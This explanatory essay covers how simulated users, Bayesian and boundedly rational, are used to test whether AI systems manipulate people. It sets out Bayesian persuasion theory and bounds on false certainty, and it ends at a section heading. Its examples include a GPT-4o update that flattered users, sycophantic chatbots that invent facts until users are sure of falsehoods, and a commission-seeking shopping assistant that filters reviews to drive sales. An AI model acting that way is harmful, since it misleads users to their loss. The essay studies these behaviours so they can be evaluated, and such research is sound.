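# Can Bayesian Simulated Users Be Manipulated?

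## What is a Bayesian simulated user, and what would count as manipulating one?

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person when developers train or test an AI system. It responds to what the system shows it roughly as a person might, with a click, a rating, a purchase or a reply. Researchers use simulated users partly to find out whether a chatbot or a recommender system (software that picks which videos, posts or products to display) would learn to manipulate people. They must choose how the simulated user forms beliefs. A Bayesian simulated user revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, so only information can change them. A boundedly rational one departs from those rules in some specified way, and may also respond to wording, repetition or a ready-made interpretation. The choice matters because a test can reveal only the kinds of manipulation to which the simulated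 user is susceptible.

### Why a system might gain by changing its user

Training pushes an AI system towards whatever raises its score, and in consumer products the score often comes from users, as clicks, watch time, thumbs-up or sales. The system can raise its score by serving users better or by changing the users themselves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. A system can therefore have an incentive to control someone's mood or beliefs without any designer intending it. In a causal diagram, this incentive exists when a path runs from the system's actions, through the person's mood or beliefs, to the reward.

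Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender system trained for long-run engagement therefore gains by moving users towards the easier tastes. But a system may never act on such an incentive, for reasons that Carroll and colleagues list in their 2023 paper, such as too little data or training.

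A mild version reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this signal probably amplified the model's sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or validate whatever the user says. The few users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The episode is good evidence that user feedback can reward pleasing people, but weaker evidence that a system will change people to make them easier to please later.

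### Why researchers test on simulated users

An experiment on real people harms its participants if the system does manipulate them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people, but limited themselves to measuring modest changes in belief and behaviour because they could not justify causing real harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up feedback, in conversations that included temptation by drugs. They note that repeating this with the public would be very costly and might be unethical. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, give the same reasons for building simulated users from psychotherapy cases. Simulation is also cheap and repeatable, and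 *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) adds that it can supply training data where real data are scarce or sensitive.

Simulated users also offer control. If someone eats a lot of dessert after using a food app, the app may have caused the habit or merely catered to it, and records of real behaviour rarely show which. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by using deliberately crude users. Their "lazy" user doesn't behave like a real person, but it doesn't need to for this purpose. It has no tastes and always takes the top recommendation, so any drift in what it consumes comes from the recommender.

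Akbulut and colleagues are more sceptical. They hold that manipulation succeeds only when a human changes her mind, so the value of a test on simulated users is limited by how realistic those users are. The two positions concern different questions, because a crude simulated user can show that a system pushes in some direction, but estimating how many people would change their minds requires a realistic one.

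Many recent simulated users are language models playing a role. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini take on twenty personas and choose between rival sales pitches. How such a user turns a message into a belief is implicit in the model. With a Bayesian user, the tester writes the rule for doing this, and the program stores the belief as a number.

### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. When a message arrives, the user multiplies:

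posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability she gives the claim before the message, and the posterior is the one she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant whether a laptop will last five years. She initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. The assistant shows her a favourable review. She believes that 60% of reviews of durable laptops are favourable, compared with 20% for flimsy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. A Bayesian user changes her beliefs only in response to information, meaning evidence whose likelihood ratio isn't 1. Showing her the same review again has no effect, provided she recognises it. She would see the same text whether or not the laptop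 is durable, so the ratio is 1.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a simulated user of this kind to talk to a chatbot about some yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which the program draws at random according to her current belief. At 70% confidence that vaccines are safe, she says so seven times in ten.
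2. The bot privately draws some data points that bear on the question (two, in their simulations).
3. The bot reports one. An impartial bot picks at random and tells the truth. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent it.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

Each real data point favours the truth with probability 3/5, so for a user who trusts the bot, each report has a likelihood ratio of 3/2. She starts at 50%, and a single report raises her belief in the side it supports to 60%. Twelve more reports for the false side than for the true side would leave her over 99% sure of a falsehood, which Chandra and colleagues treat as catastrophic.

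In the fourth step, the user works out how probable a report was by using a model of how the bot picks its reports. The program stores this model separately from the bot's real behaviour, and the choice of model is important. One version of the user assumes the bot is impartial. Another suspects the bot is sycophantic, and estimates how sycophantic it is along with the fact itself. Both versions apply Bayes' rule correctly.

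### Four assumptions in one phrase

People who call a user "Bayesian rational" often assume four things at once:

- Updating: she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- Known selection: she knows the sender's disclosure policy. The sender is whoever chooses what she sees, and the disclosure policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it turns what it knows into messages.
- Accurate prior: her starting probabilities match the real frequencies.
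- Stable utility: she picks the option with the highest expected utility (the value of each outcome to her, weighted by its probability), and her preferences stay fixed.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. In an old puzzle, updating holds but known selection fails. Of three prisoners, a, b and c, two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a just rules out the possibility that b survives, his own chance of dying falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would have fallen just as far had the jailer named c, so a could have reached the same conclusion without asking. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the mistake to his ignoring how the jailer chooses. The jailer will never name a. If c is the survivor, he has to say "b", but if a is the survivor, he can say either name. If he then chooses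 by tossing a fair coin, "b" is twice as probable when c survives as when a does, and the correct calculation puts a's chance of dying back at 2/3. Ignoring the selection rule is harmless only if the message was equally probable in every situation it leaves open, which Grünwald and Halpern show is rather rare.

The laptop shopper can make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant has ten independent reviews and shows her a favourable one whenever it has one. She is then almost certain to see praise for a durable laptop, and 89% likely to see it for a flimsy one, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.12. An informed Bayesian user, who knows this policy, ends up 22% confident that the laptop is durable, while a naive one, who thinks the assistant picked a review at random, still ends up at 43%.

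Bayes' rule also doesn't guarantee a correct prior. If half of such laptops are in fact durable, a single randomly chosen favourable review should bring the shopper's estimate to 75%, so her estimate of 43% is too low even if she reasons perfectly.

She decides whether to buy by combining her belief with a stable utility function. If a durable laptop is worth $300 more to her than its price and a flimsy one $200 less, buying has the higher expected utility when she thinks the probability that the laptop is durable is above 40%. So she buys at 43% and walks away at 22%.

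Here, boundedly rational users lack correct Bayesian updating, stable utility or both. A user with correlation neglect treats messages from a shared source as independent. If she reads five copies of one review with a likelihood ratio of 3, she multiplies her odds by 243 when she should multiply them by 3. (One could also say that she updates correctly from a false belief about where the reviews come from, so the line between her and the naive Bayesian user is not sharp.) A user open to framing reacts to wording that adds no relevant information. "90% survive" and "10% die" report the same fact about an operation, so switching between them should change nothing unless the surgeon's choice of words is itself a clue. If the switch changes her estimate of the risk, she is not updating correctly, and if it changes only her choice, her utility is not stable. The users in the 2022 recommender study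 by Carroll and colleagues also lack stable utility, because their tastes change with what they see. Any of these users can have a wrong prior as well, and a fair comparison should give them all the same prior.

### Four tests of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and reports that some philosophers think no definition will cover all the cases. An evaluator can work without an agreed definition by running four useful checks on a simulated user, each of which detects something relevant to one or more of these accounts.

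- The choice test: her choice moves in the sender's favour.
- The welfare test: she ends up worse off by her own goals.
- The accuracy test: her beliefs become less accurate.
- The route test: the influence works by a route she would reject if she saw it.

The choice test is the loosest, since an honest advertisement for a good product also meets it. The welfare test resembles the philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, which rests partly on its tendency to go against the target's self-interest. The accuracy and route tests are close to two questions the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980, whether the interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person subject to it. The route test also draws partly on the popular view that manipulation is hidden influence. That view doesn't easily account for nagging and guilt trips, which,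 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, are hard to miss. The route test can cover them because it depends on what the user would reject rather than what she fails to notice.

Simulation makes the first three tests computable, because the tester knows the truth, the user's probabilities and her utilities. The tester still needs a baseline. Comparing the user with her former self would count ordinary learning as damage, so Carroll and colleagues (2022) compare her with how she would have changed under a random recommender. If her preferences shift, someone must also decide which preferences count, since a user whose tastes a system has overwritten may be quite content when judged by her new ones. A rough substitute for the route test is to tell the simulated user the disclosure policy and see whether she still makes the same choice.

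The tests can give conflicting results, even in the laptop example. Suppose the laptop is durable and the assistant, which earns a commission, filters the reviews as before. The naive shopper's belief that the laptop is durable rises from 20% to 43%, and she buys it. The assistant has moved her choice in its favour by a method she would reject, since she wouldn't have bought the laptop had she known about the filter. Yet she is $300 better off, and her belief is closer to the truth. Now suppose the laptop is flimsy and an honest assistant draws one review at random, which happens to be favourable. She buys the laptop, loses $200 and ends up with a less accurate belief, even though there is nothing objectionable about how the assistant chose the review.

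A single conversation can mislead because luck affects its outcome, so the welfare and accuracy tests should be applied to a disclosure policy over many simulated users. When one laptop in five is durable, the filter costs a naive shopper about $83 on average, while the honest policy leaves her about $4 better off. The filter also leaves her beliefs further from the truth, by average squared error, than if she had seen no review.

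Experiments on people produce similar splits. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) studied AI shopping assistants with a task modelled on online retail. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that, across two experiments with 2,012 participants, a chatbot that actively persuaded got many more people to choose randomly sponsored eBooks than ordinary search placement did. The experimenters also measured whether people would rather keep their book or have a dollar, and found no significant decline in the preference for keeping the book. The result therefore meets the choice test but not the welfare test, although a one-dollar measure could easily miss a small loss. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour,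 so neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a man who stands to inherit from a cousin who is firmly convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. The man gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that they will lead him to suicide, and they do. The cousin reasons well throughout and acts on his own considered values. If the arguments are sound, his beliefs have improved. Of the four tests, only the choice test clearly counts this as manipulation, unless the "route" includes the speaker's motive. Gorin concludes that a rational person can be manipulated with good reasons alone. Economists study a more exact version of the problem, Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender picks a disclosure policy and the user knows what it is.

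## How much can a sender gain from a Bayesian user who knows its policy?

A sender can influence a Bayesian user who knows its disclosure policy, because the sender still controls how much she learns. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

### The prosecutor and the shopping assistant

The prosecutor and the judge both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to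 ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a less reliable investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

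The prosecutor can't get more convictions than this. If the investigation incriminated more innocent people, an incriminated defendant would be less than 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge would acquit everybody. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes the extreme case, in which the prosecutor always claims guilt and a judge who knows this learns nothing from the claim.

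The same numbers can describe an AI shopping assistant. Suppose 30% of the products a shopper asks about are good for her and 70% are bad. A good product is worth $100 more to her than its price and a bad one $100 less, so she buys if she thinks the product is at least 50% likely to be good. The assistant knows which products are good and earns a commission on every sale. She never buys if it tells her nothing, and she buys 30% of the time if it always tells her whether the product is good. Its best policy is to recommend every good product and three out of every seven bad ones. She then buys 60% of the time, even though she knows about the policy and the commission.

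When the shopper declines a product under this policy, she is certain that it is bad, because the assistant recommends all the good ones. When she buys, she is indifferent between buying and not buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal policies have these features quite generally. They compare the sender to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them. His frankness makes the other customers believe him, ideally just enough to buy.

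### Bayes-plausibility and the sender's best payoff

The assistant's policy gives the shopper a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. A distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior is called Bayes-plausible. Every policy that a Bayesian user knows must produce such a distribution, because averaging the probability of the claim given each message, weighted by the chance of that message, gives the overall probability of the claim.

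Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other constraint. Whatever Bayes-plausible set of posteriors the sender would like, some disclosure policy produces it, and a formula gives the policy:

chance of the message if the claim is true = (posterior after the message × overall chance of the message) ÷ prior

If the claim is false, the same formula applies, using the probabilities that it is false. In the shopping example, the assistant recommends a good product with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 and a bad one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7.

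The sender can therefore choose posteriors directly instead of messages. On a graph of the assistant's chance of a sale against the shopper's belief, the chance is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. A sale is worth 1 to the assistant, so this chance is also its expected payoff. A policy that leads to two possible posteriors corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, and the line's height at the prior is the assistant's average payoff. The best line runs from a belief of 0, where the payoff is 0, to a belief of 0.5, where it is 1. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

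Finding the best line for every prior traces out the concave closure, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Here it equals twice the prior up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. Its height at the prior is the most a sender can get from any policy, and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when the closure is higher than the graph at that prior. Economists call this method concavification.

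The sender's possible gain depends on how its reward varies with the user's belief. If an assistant's reward were proportional to the shopper's stated confidence in the product, every policy would earn the same on average, because no policy can change her average confidence. A tester who measured persuasion by the average confidence of Bayesian users who know the policy would therefore find no persuasion. If the reward is a concave function of the user's belief, the sender does best by saying nothing, and if it is convex, by revealing everything.

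In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist can fund a study to influence a politician. He funds either a study that reveals the whole truth or no study at all, depending on how closely his preferred policy follows the one that is best for society. But when the user picks from a short list of options, such as buying or not, the sender can almost always gain, as long as there is some fact it would like her to know.

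### How often a sender can produce high confidence

Bayes-plausibility limits how often a sender can make a user confident. Suppose a policy brings her to a posterior of p or more with probability q. Her average posterior must equal her prior, and these cases contribute at least q × p to that average, so q can't exceed the prior divided by p. For the shopper, the chance of reaching 50% confidence is at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%, which the assistant's policy achieves. The limit is about 33% for 90% confidence and about 30% for 99% confidence.

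Many of these users would be right to be confident. But an evaluator mostly wants to know how often a sender can make someone confident of a falsehood, possibly over a long conversation. Here we can find the answer by tracking the user's odds.

Suppose the claim is false. After each message, the user multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of that message. Let L be the running product of these ratios, which starts at 1. The next message will be m with the probability that m has when the claim is false, so the average value of the next ratio is:

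sum over m of P(m if false) × [P(m if true) ÷ P(m if false)] = sum over m of P(m if true) = 1

(If some messages are possible only when the claim is true, the average is below 1, and the limit derived here still holds.) L therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt. His chance of ever having $99 is at most 1 in 99. If it were higher, he could stop on reaching $99 and make a profit on average, which is impossible with fair games. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Ville's inequality gives the general result that the chance of L ever reaching a value c is at most 1/c.

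To reach a posterior of p, the user needs odds of p/(1 − p), so L must reach p/(1 − p) divided by her prior odds. This gives the bound:

chance of ever reaching p if the claim is false ≤ prior odds × (1 − p)/p

A user who starts at 50% on a false claim has prior odds of 1, so her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it is at most 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. Chandra and colleagues treat this outcome as catastrophic in their simulations of sycophantic chatbots. If their user knew exactly how the bot picked its reports, it could happen in at most about 1% of conversations, however long they were. The protection is weaker for a user who already leans towards the falsehood. Starting at 90% gives her prior odds of 9, which raises the bound to 1 in 11. Even 1% matters for a popular chatbot, because the bound would permit about 10,000 catastrophes in a million conversations with users who start at 50%.

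If a product is bad, the chance that the shopper ever reaches 50% confidence that it is good is at most 3/7. The assistant already recommends exactly 3/7 of bad products, so it could not sell more by spreading its advice over many messages.

The sender can't get around this bound by talking until the user is convinced, either. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, proves the same bound, which D. Kerridge published in 1963, and stresses that it holds no matter when the sender stops. A sender that refuses to stop until the user believes the falsehood will usually never stop. By contrast, a researcher who uses ordinary significance tests can keep collecting data until the result looks as significant as he likes. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies Ville's inequality to avoid this problem, so that a company can check an experiment after every observation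 while keeping the risk of a false alarm within a chosen limit.

The bound for false claims holds even if the user's prior is inaccurate, as long as she assigns the right probabilities to messages and knows how the sender adapts to her replies. The simpler limit, the prior divided by p, applies to real frequencies only if her prior is also accurate.

### Why free information can't hurt on average

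A Bayesian user who knows the policy also has some protection against bad decisions. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

The proof is short:

1. Let A be the option the user would choose without the information.
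2. After any message, she can still choose A. She picks whichever option has the highest expected utility given the message, so she expects to do at least as well as with A.
3. This is true for every message, so it is also true on average over all the messages she might receive.
4. The average expected utility of A over all the messages is just the expected utility of A before any message arrived.

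So her expected utility with the information is at least as high as without it. The mathematical reason, as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a general version and suggests reading it as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself.

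The theorem doesn't depend on the sender's motives, so it applies to a prosecutor or an assistant seeking commission as much as to a friend. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists its main assumptions, including that the user's choices don't affect which state of the world is true and that she will stick to her plan for using the information. Schwarz adds cases in which learning something changes the value of an option. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may prefer not to hear who the murderer is, because the answer would spoil the novel. The theorem can also fail when others react to what the user knows, for example if a shop raises its price for customers who have read a good review. None of this happens in the shopping case as described, because the price is fixed and the advice affects only her belief.

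### How little the user may gain

The theorem rules out an average loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. With no evidence, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With the prosecutor's evidence, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones, so she is again right about 70. With full disclosure, she would be right about all 100. Likewise, the shopper gains $100 on each of 30 good products and loses $100 on each of 30 bad ones, so the assistant's advice is worth nothing to her on average. Full disclosure would be worth $30 per product.

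The sender took the entire benefit of the information. It gave the shopper just enough reason to buy to leave them indifferent between buying and not buying, so the shopper gained nothing by switching to buying.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a misaligned AI that advises a person on many questions at once. In their model, the person tries to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions correctly, while the AI's goal is for her to guess "yes" as often as possible. She knows the AI's policy. If the answers are independent of one another, she guesses no better than she would without the AI. If they are correlated, she may benefit, because a message about one question also carries information about others, and the AI can't tune its advice on each question separately. But the AI's best policy still closes at most half the gap between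 her unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy, so someone who would get 70% right alone could reach at most 85%. Yachbes and Tardos also construct a case with six correlated questions in which she does about 26% better than she would alone.

A user does better when she has evidence of her own. Suppose that after hearing from the assistant, the shopper can read one randomly chosen, independent review, and that 60% of reviews of good products are favourable, against 20% for bad ones. If the assistant kept its old policy, she would buy a recommended product only if the review was favourable, and sales would fall from 60% to 24%. The assistant does best by recommending fewer bad products, only three in fourteen of them. A recommendation then makes her two-thirds confident that the product is good, so she buys even after an unfavourable review. Sales are then 45%, and she gains $15 per product on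 average, compared with $4 from the review alone. She benefits from having access to the review even though it never changes her decision, because the assistant has to be more informative to ensure that she buys even when the review is unfavourable.

Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude from their model that if real people systematically lose from someone's efforts to persuade them, they are probably not fully rational. So if informed Bayesian users in a simulation do worse on average than they would with no message, the simulation must contain an error or break one of the theorem's assumptions.

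### Is it manipulation?

Of the four tests from the previous section, the assistant's policy clearly meets only the choice test. The policy raises purchases from 0% to 60%, twice the rate under full disclosure.

The result of the welfare test depends on the baseline. On average, the shopper does as well as she would if the assistant stayed silent, but loses $30 per product compared with full disclosure. An evaluator will call this harm if they think an assistant owes its user everything it knows, but not if they think it only owes her not to leave her worse off than before. The average also doesn't show that some shoppers bought bad products and lost $100 each.

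Her beliefs become more accurate, so the policy does not meet the accuracy test. The average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.15, because she now recognises 40 of the 70 bad products with certainty. This also follows from Good's theorem, because reporting a probability is a choice, and free information can't make her do worse on average if she aims to minimise squared error.

The rough version of the route test is to tell her the policy. That changes nothing here, because she already knows the policy and buys anyway. This version of the test can never detect anything with an informed Bayesian user, so passing it is no evidence that the assistant is well behaved.

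By most common definitions, this isn't manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and the shopper understands everything except whether this particular product is good. Akbulut and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on transparent goals and on evidence that survives the target's scrutiny. The assistant's advice fits their description of rational persuasion. Carroll and colleagues (2023) characterise manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The assistant has an incentive to influence her and arguably intends to, but its policy isn't covert, and whether it harms her again depends on the baseline.

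Even so, these conclusions may be too lenient. A shopper who could choose the assistant's policy would choose full disclosure, and she accepts the actual policy only because she has no better source. The tests also cover only effects on the user, so an evaluator who relied on them would miss harm to others. When the prosecutor persuades the judge, the judge does no worse by her own standards, but 30 innocent people go to prison.

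The same technique can serve a benevolent purpose. Dughmi and Xu describe a financial adviser whose client cares only about short-term returns. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be poor, solid or volatile, and the volatile type has the highest short-term return but does badly in the long run. If the adviser reveals everything, the client picks a volatile stock whenever there is one and ends up with a solid stock a third of the time. The adviser can instead recommend the solid stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise recommend one of the two at random. The client follows this advice and holds a solid stock five-ninths of the time. Full disclosure would give him higher short-term returns on average, but the adviser's policy may serve him better in the long run.

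### Why commitment matters

The assistant's 60% depends on its sticking to the policy. Once it knows that a product is bad, it would earn more by recommending the product anyway. If the shopper knows that it can do this every time, she will assume that it recommends everything, so she will learn nothing from its recommendations and will never buy.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several situations in which a sender is committed. Prosecutors in the United States have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools choose a grading system before they know how students will do, and medical researchers who want to publish a trial in a major journal must register it before enrolling anyone. In other cases the user sees both the test and its result, as when a software company offers a free trial. Dughmi and Xu mention that repeated dealings can also commit a sender,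 because it loses credibility if it exploits its users.

Software can be more committed than a person, since an AI model may apply the same rule to millions of users until its developer updates it. But the user must also know the rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to supply this knowledge in the conversation itself, by prompting a language model to explain its disclosure policy to the person it is persuading, along with the Bayesian calculation that favours its proposal. However, stating a policy doesn't bind the model to it, so a careful user would want an independent reason to believe the statement.

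Even when the sender can't commit to a policy, the model gives an upper limit on its gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't gain more from any other form of communication with the same Bayesian user. So if an assistant gets more than 60% of informed Bayesian shoppers with these priors and preferences to buy, something other than information is influencing them, or they have misunderstood the policy.

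### What changes when the user only partly trusts the policy

Many senders are only partly committed to their policy. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender that announces a policy but follows it only with some probability, called its credibility. Otherwise, it sees the truth and sends whatever message it likes. The user knows the sender's credibility but can't tell whether the message she received followed the policy.

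In the shopping case, suppose the assistant's credibility is 80%, meaning that it follows its announced policy 80% of the time and recommends the product regardless the other 20%. To keep its recommendations believable, it announces a stricter policy that recommends only two of every seven bad products. Together with the recommendations it makes regardless, this brings the total back to three of every seven, so sales stay at 60%. As its credibility falls, the assistant must announce increasingly strict policies, until at 4/7 (about 57%) it has to promise complete honesty. Below that, even promising complete honesty can't keep its recommendations believable, and sales fall from 60% to zero.

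Lipnowski and colleagues show that such collapses are common, though they rarely happen when credibility falls just short of 100%. They also show that a user can benefit from a less credible sender. In their example, a government wants a firm to invest and publishes a report on the economy through its central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. When the bank is fully credible, the government chooses a vague report that produces an average investment of 3/2 and leaves the firm's expected profit at 1/4, the same as with no report. When the bank's credibility is two-thirds, the government has to commission a fully revealing report to keep its good news believable. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If credibility falls any lower, the government stops informing the firm, which then always invests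 1.

The shopper doesn't benefit in this way from falling credibility, because she has only two options and the assistant already tells her the full truth whenever it fails to recommend a product. She does benefit if the assistant can't fake evidence. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, compare senders that can say anything with senders that can withhold evidence but not forge it. Their model gives the following results for the shopping case:

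| Credibility | Sales if the assistant can say anything | Shopper's correct decisions | Sales if it can only withhold evidence | Shopper's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

An assistant that can't forge evidence can sell bad products by staying silent about them, but only if it often stays silent about good ones too. When it isn't committed and has proof that a product is good, it shows the proof. The less credible it is, the more likely an unproven product is to be bad. Below 70% credibility, the shopper refuses to buy without proof and learns the truth every time. With full commitment, the assistant can keep its promise to stay silent about good products, so she keeps buying without proof and the ban on forgery makes no difference.

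## What happens when the user does not know how messages are selected?

A sender that never lies can still make a user certain of a falsehood if she doesn't know how it chooses what to tell her. This can happen even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

### Choosing between two true facts

Suppose a shopping assistant tries to sell a product to a shopper over many rounds of conversation. In each round, the assistant sees two new facts about the product. Each fact is favourable with probability 0.6 if the product is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The assistant truthfully reports one of the two facts, and picks a favourable one whenever it can. The shopper initially believes there is a 50% chance that the product is good.

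If the product is bad, both facts are unfavourable with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the assistant has something favourable to report 64% of the time. If the product is good, this rises to 84%.

A naive shopper thinks the assistant picks one of the two facts at random. She multiplies her odds that the product is good by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 after a favourable report and by 2/3 after an unfavourable one. One report of each kind cancels out, so her confidence grows as long as more than half of the reports are favourable. Over 100 rounds about a bad product, she typically hears 64 favourable reports and 36 unfavourable ones. This surplus of 28 raises her odds to 1.5 to the power of 28, or about 85,000 to 1. She needs a surplus of 12 to become 99% sure, which takes 43 rounds on average, and more than 95% of naive shoppers become that sure within 100 rounds.

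An informed shopper knows the assistant's rule. For her, a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.31, and an unfavourable one 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.44. An unfavourable report shifts her belief much more because the assistant passes one on only when it has nothing better. The same 64 favourable and 36 unfavourable reports leave her with odds of about 130,000 to 1 that the product is bad. Her confidence in the product grows only if more than 75% of the reports are favourable. In the long run a good product exceeds that level and a bad one doesn't, so she converges on the truth.

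### A chatbot that follows the user's opinion

Unlike the shopping assistant, which always pushes in the same direction, a sycophantic chatbot pushes in whichever direction the user leans, so it may lead her to the truth or away from it. Chandra and colleagues simulated this case using the four-step rounds described earlier and the same probabilities as in the shopping example. The bot was sycophantic in some fraction of rounds, its sycophancy rate, and impartial in the others. They tried eleven rates from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

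The simulations compared bots that were allowed to invent facts with bots that were not. Suppose the user says she is worried about vaccines. One of the day's two headlines reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A factual bot in sycophantic mode tells her about the allergic reaction. A bot that can invent facts might do the same, or it might tell her that the study found a link.

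They also compared naive users with informed ones. The informed user knows both ways the bot might respond, but not its sycophancy rate. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| | Bot may invent facts | Bot must report true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | False certainty rises with the sycophancy rate and reaches 50% of conversations | Less common, but still rises with the sycophancy rate |
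| Informed user | Far less common; above the impartial baseline at rates of 0.1 to 0.5, then declines | Far less common than for naive users; above the baseline from 0.2 upwards |

The 50% figure is for a naive user whose bot is sycophantic in every round. The bot's reports then contain no information about vaccines, and she becomes certain of whichever side she happened to favour early on. For naive users, both kinds of bot produced a statistically significant increase over an impartial bot, even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1.

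In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation of inventing bots with 50 rounds instead of 100. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of naive users became falsely certain. Fewer than 0.2% of informed users did at any sycophancy rate. However, these simulations had only 800 to 1,500 runs per setting, too few to detect the small increases that Chandra and colleagues found with 10,000.

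Some of this damage might come from the invented reports rather than from the bot's agreeing with the user. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues added a bot that invents reports at random, whatever the user has said. Naive users reached false certainty less often with this bot than with the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. The feedback between the user's opinion and the bot's replies therefore adds to the harm.

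### How an informed user protects herself

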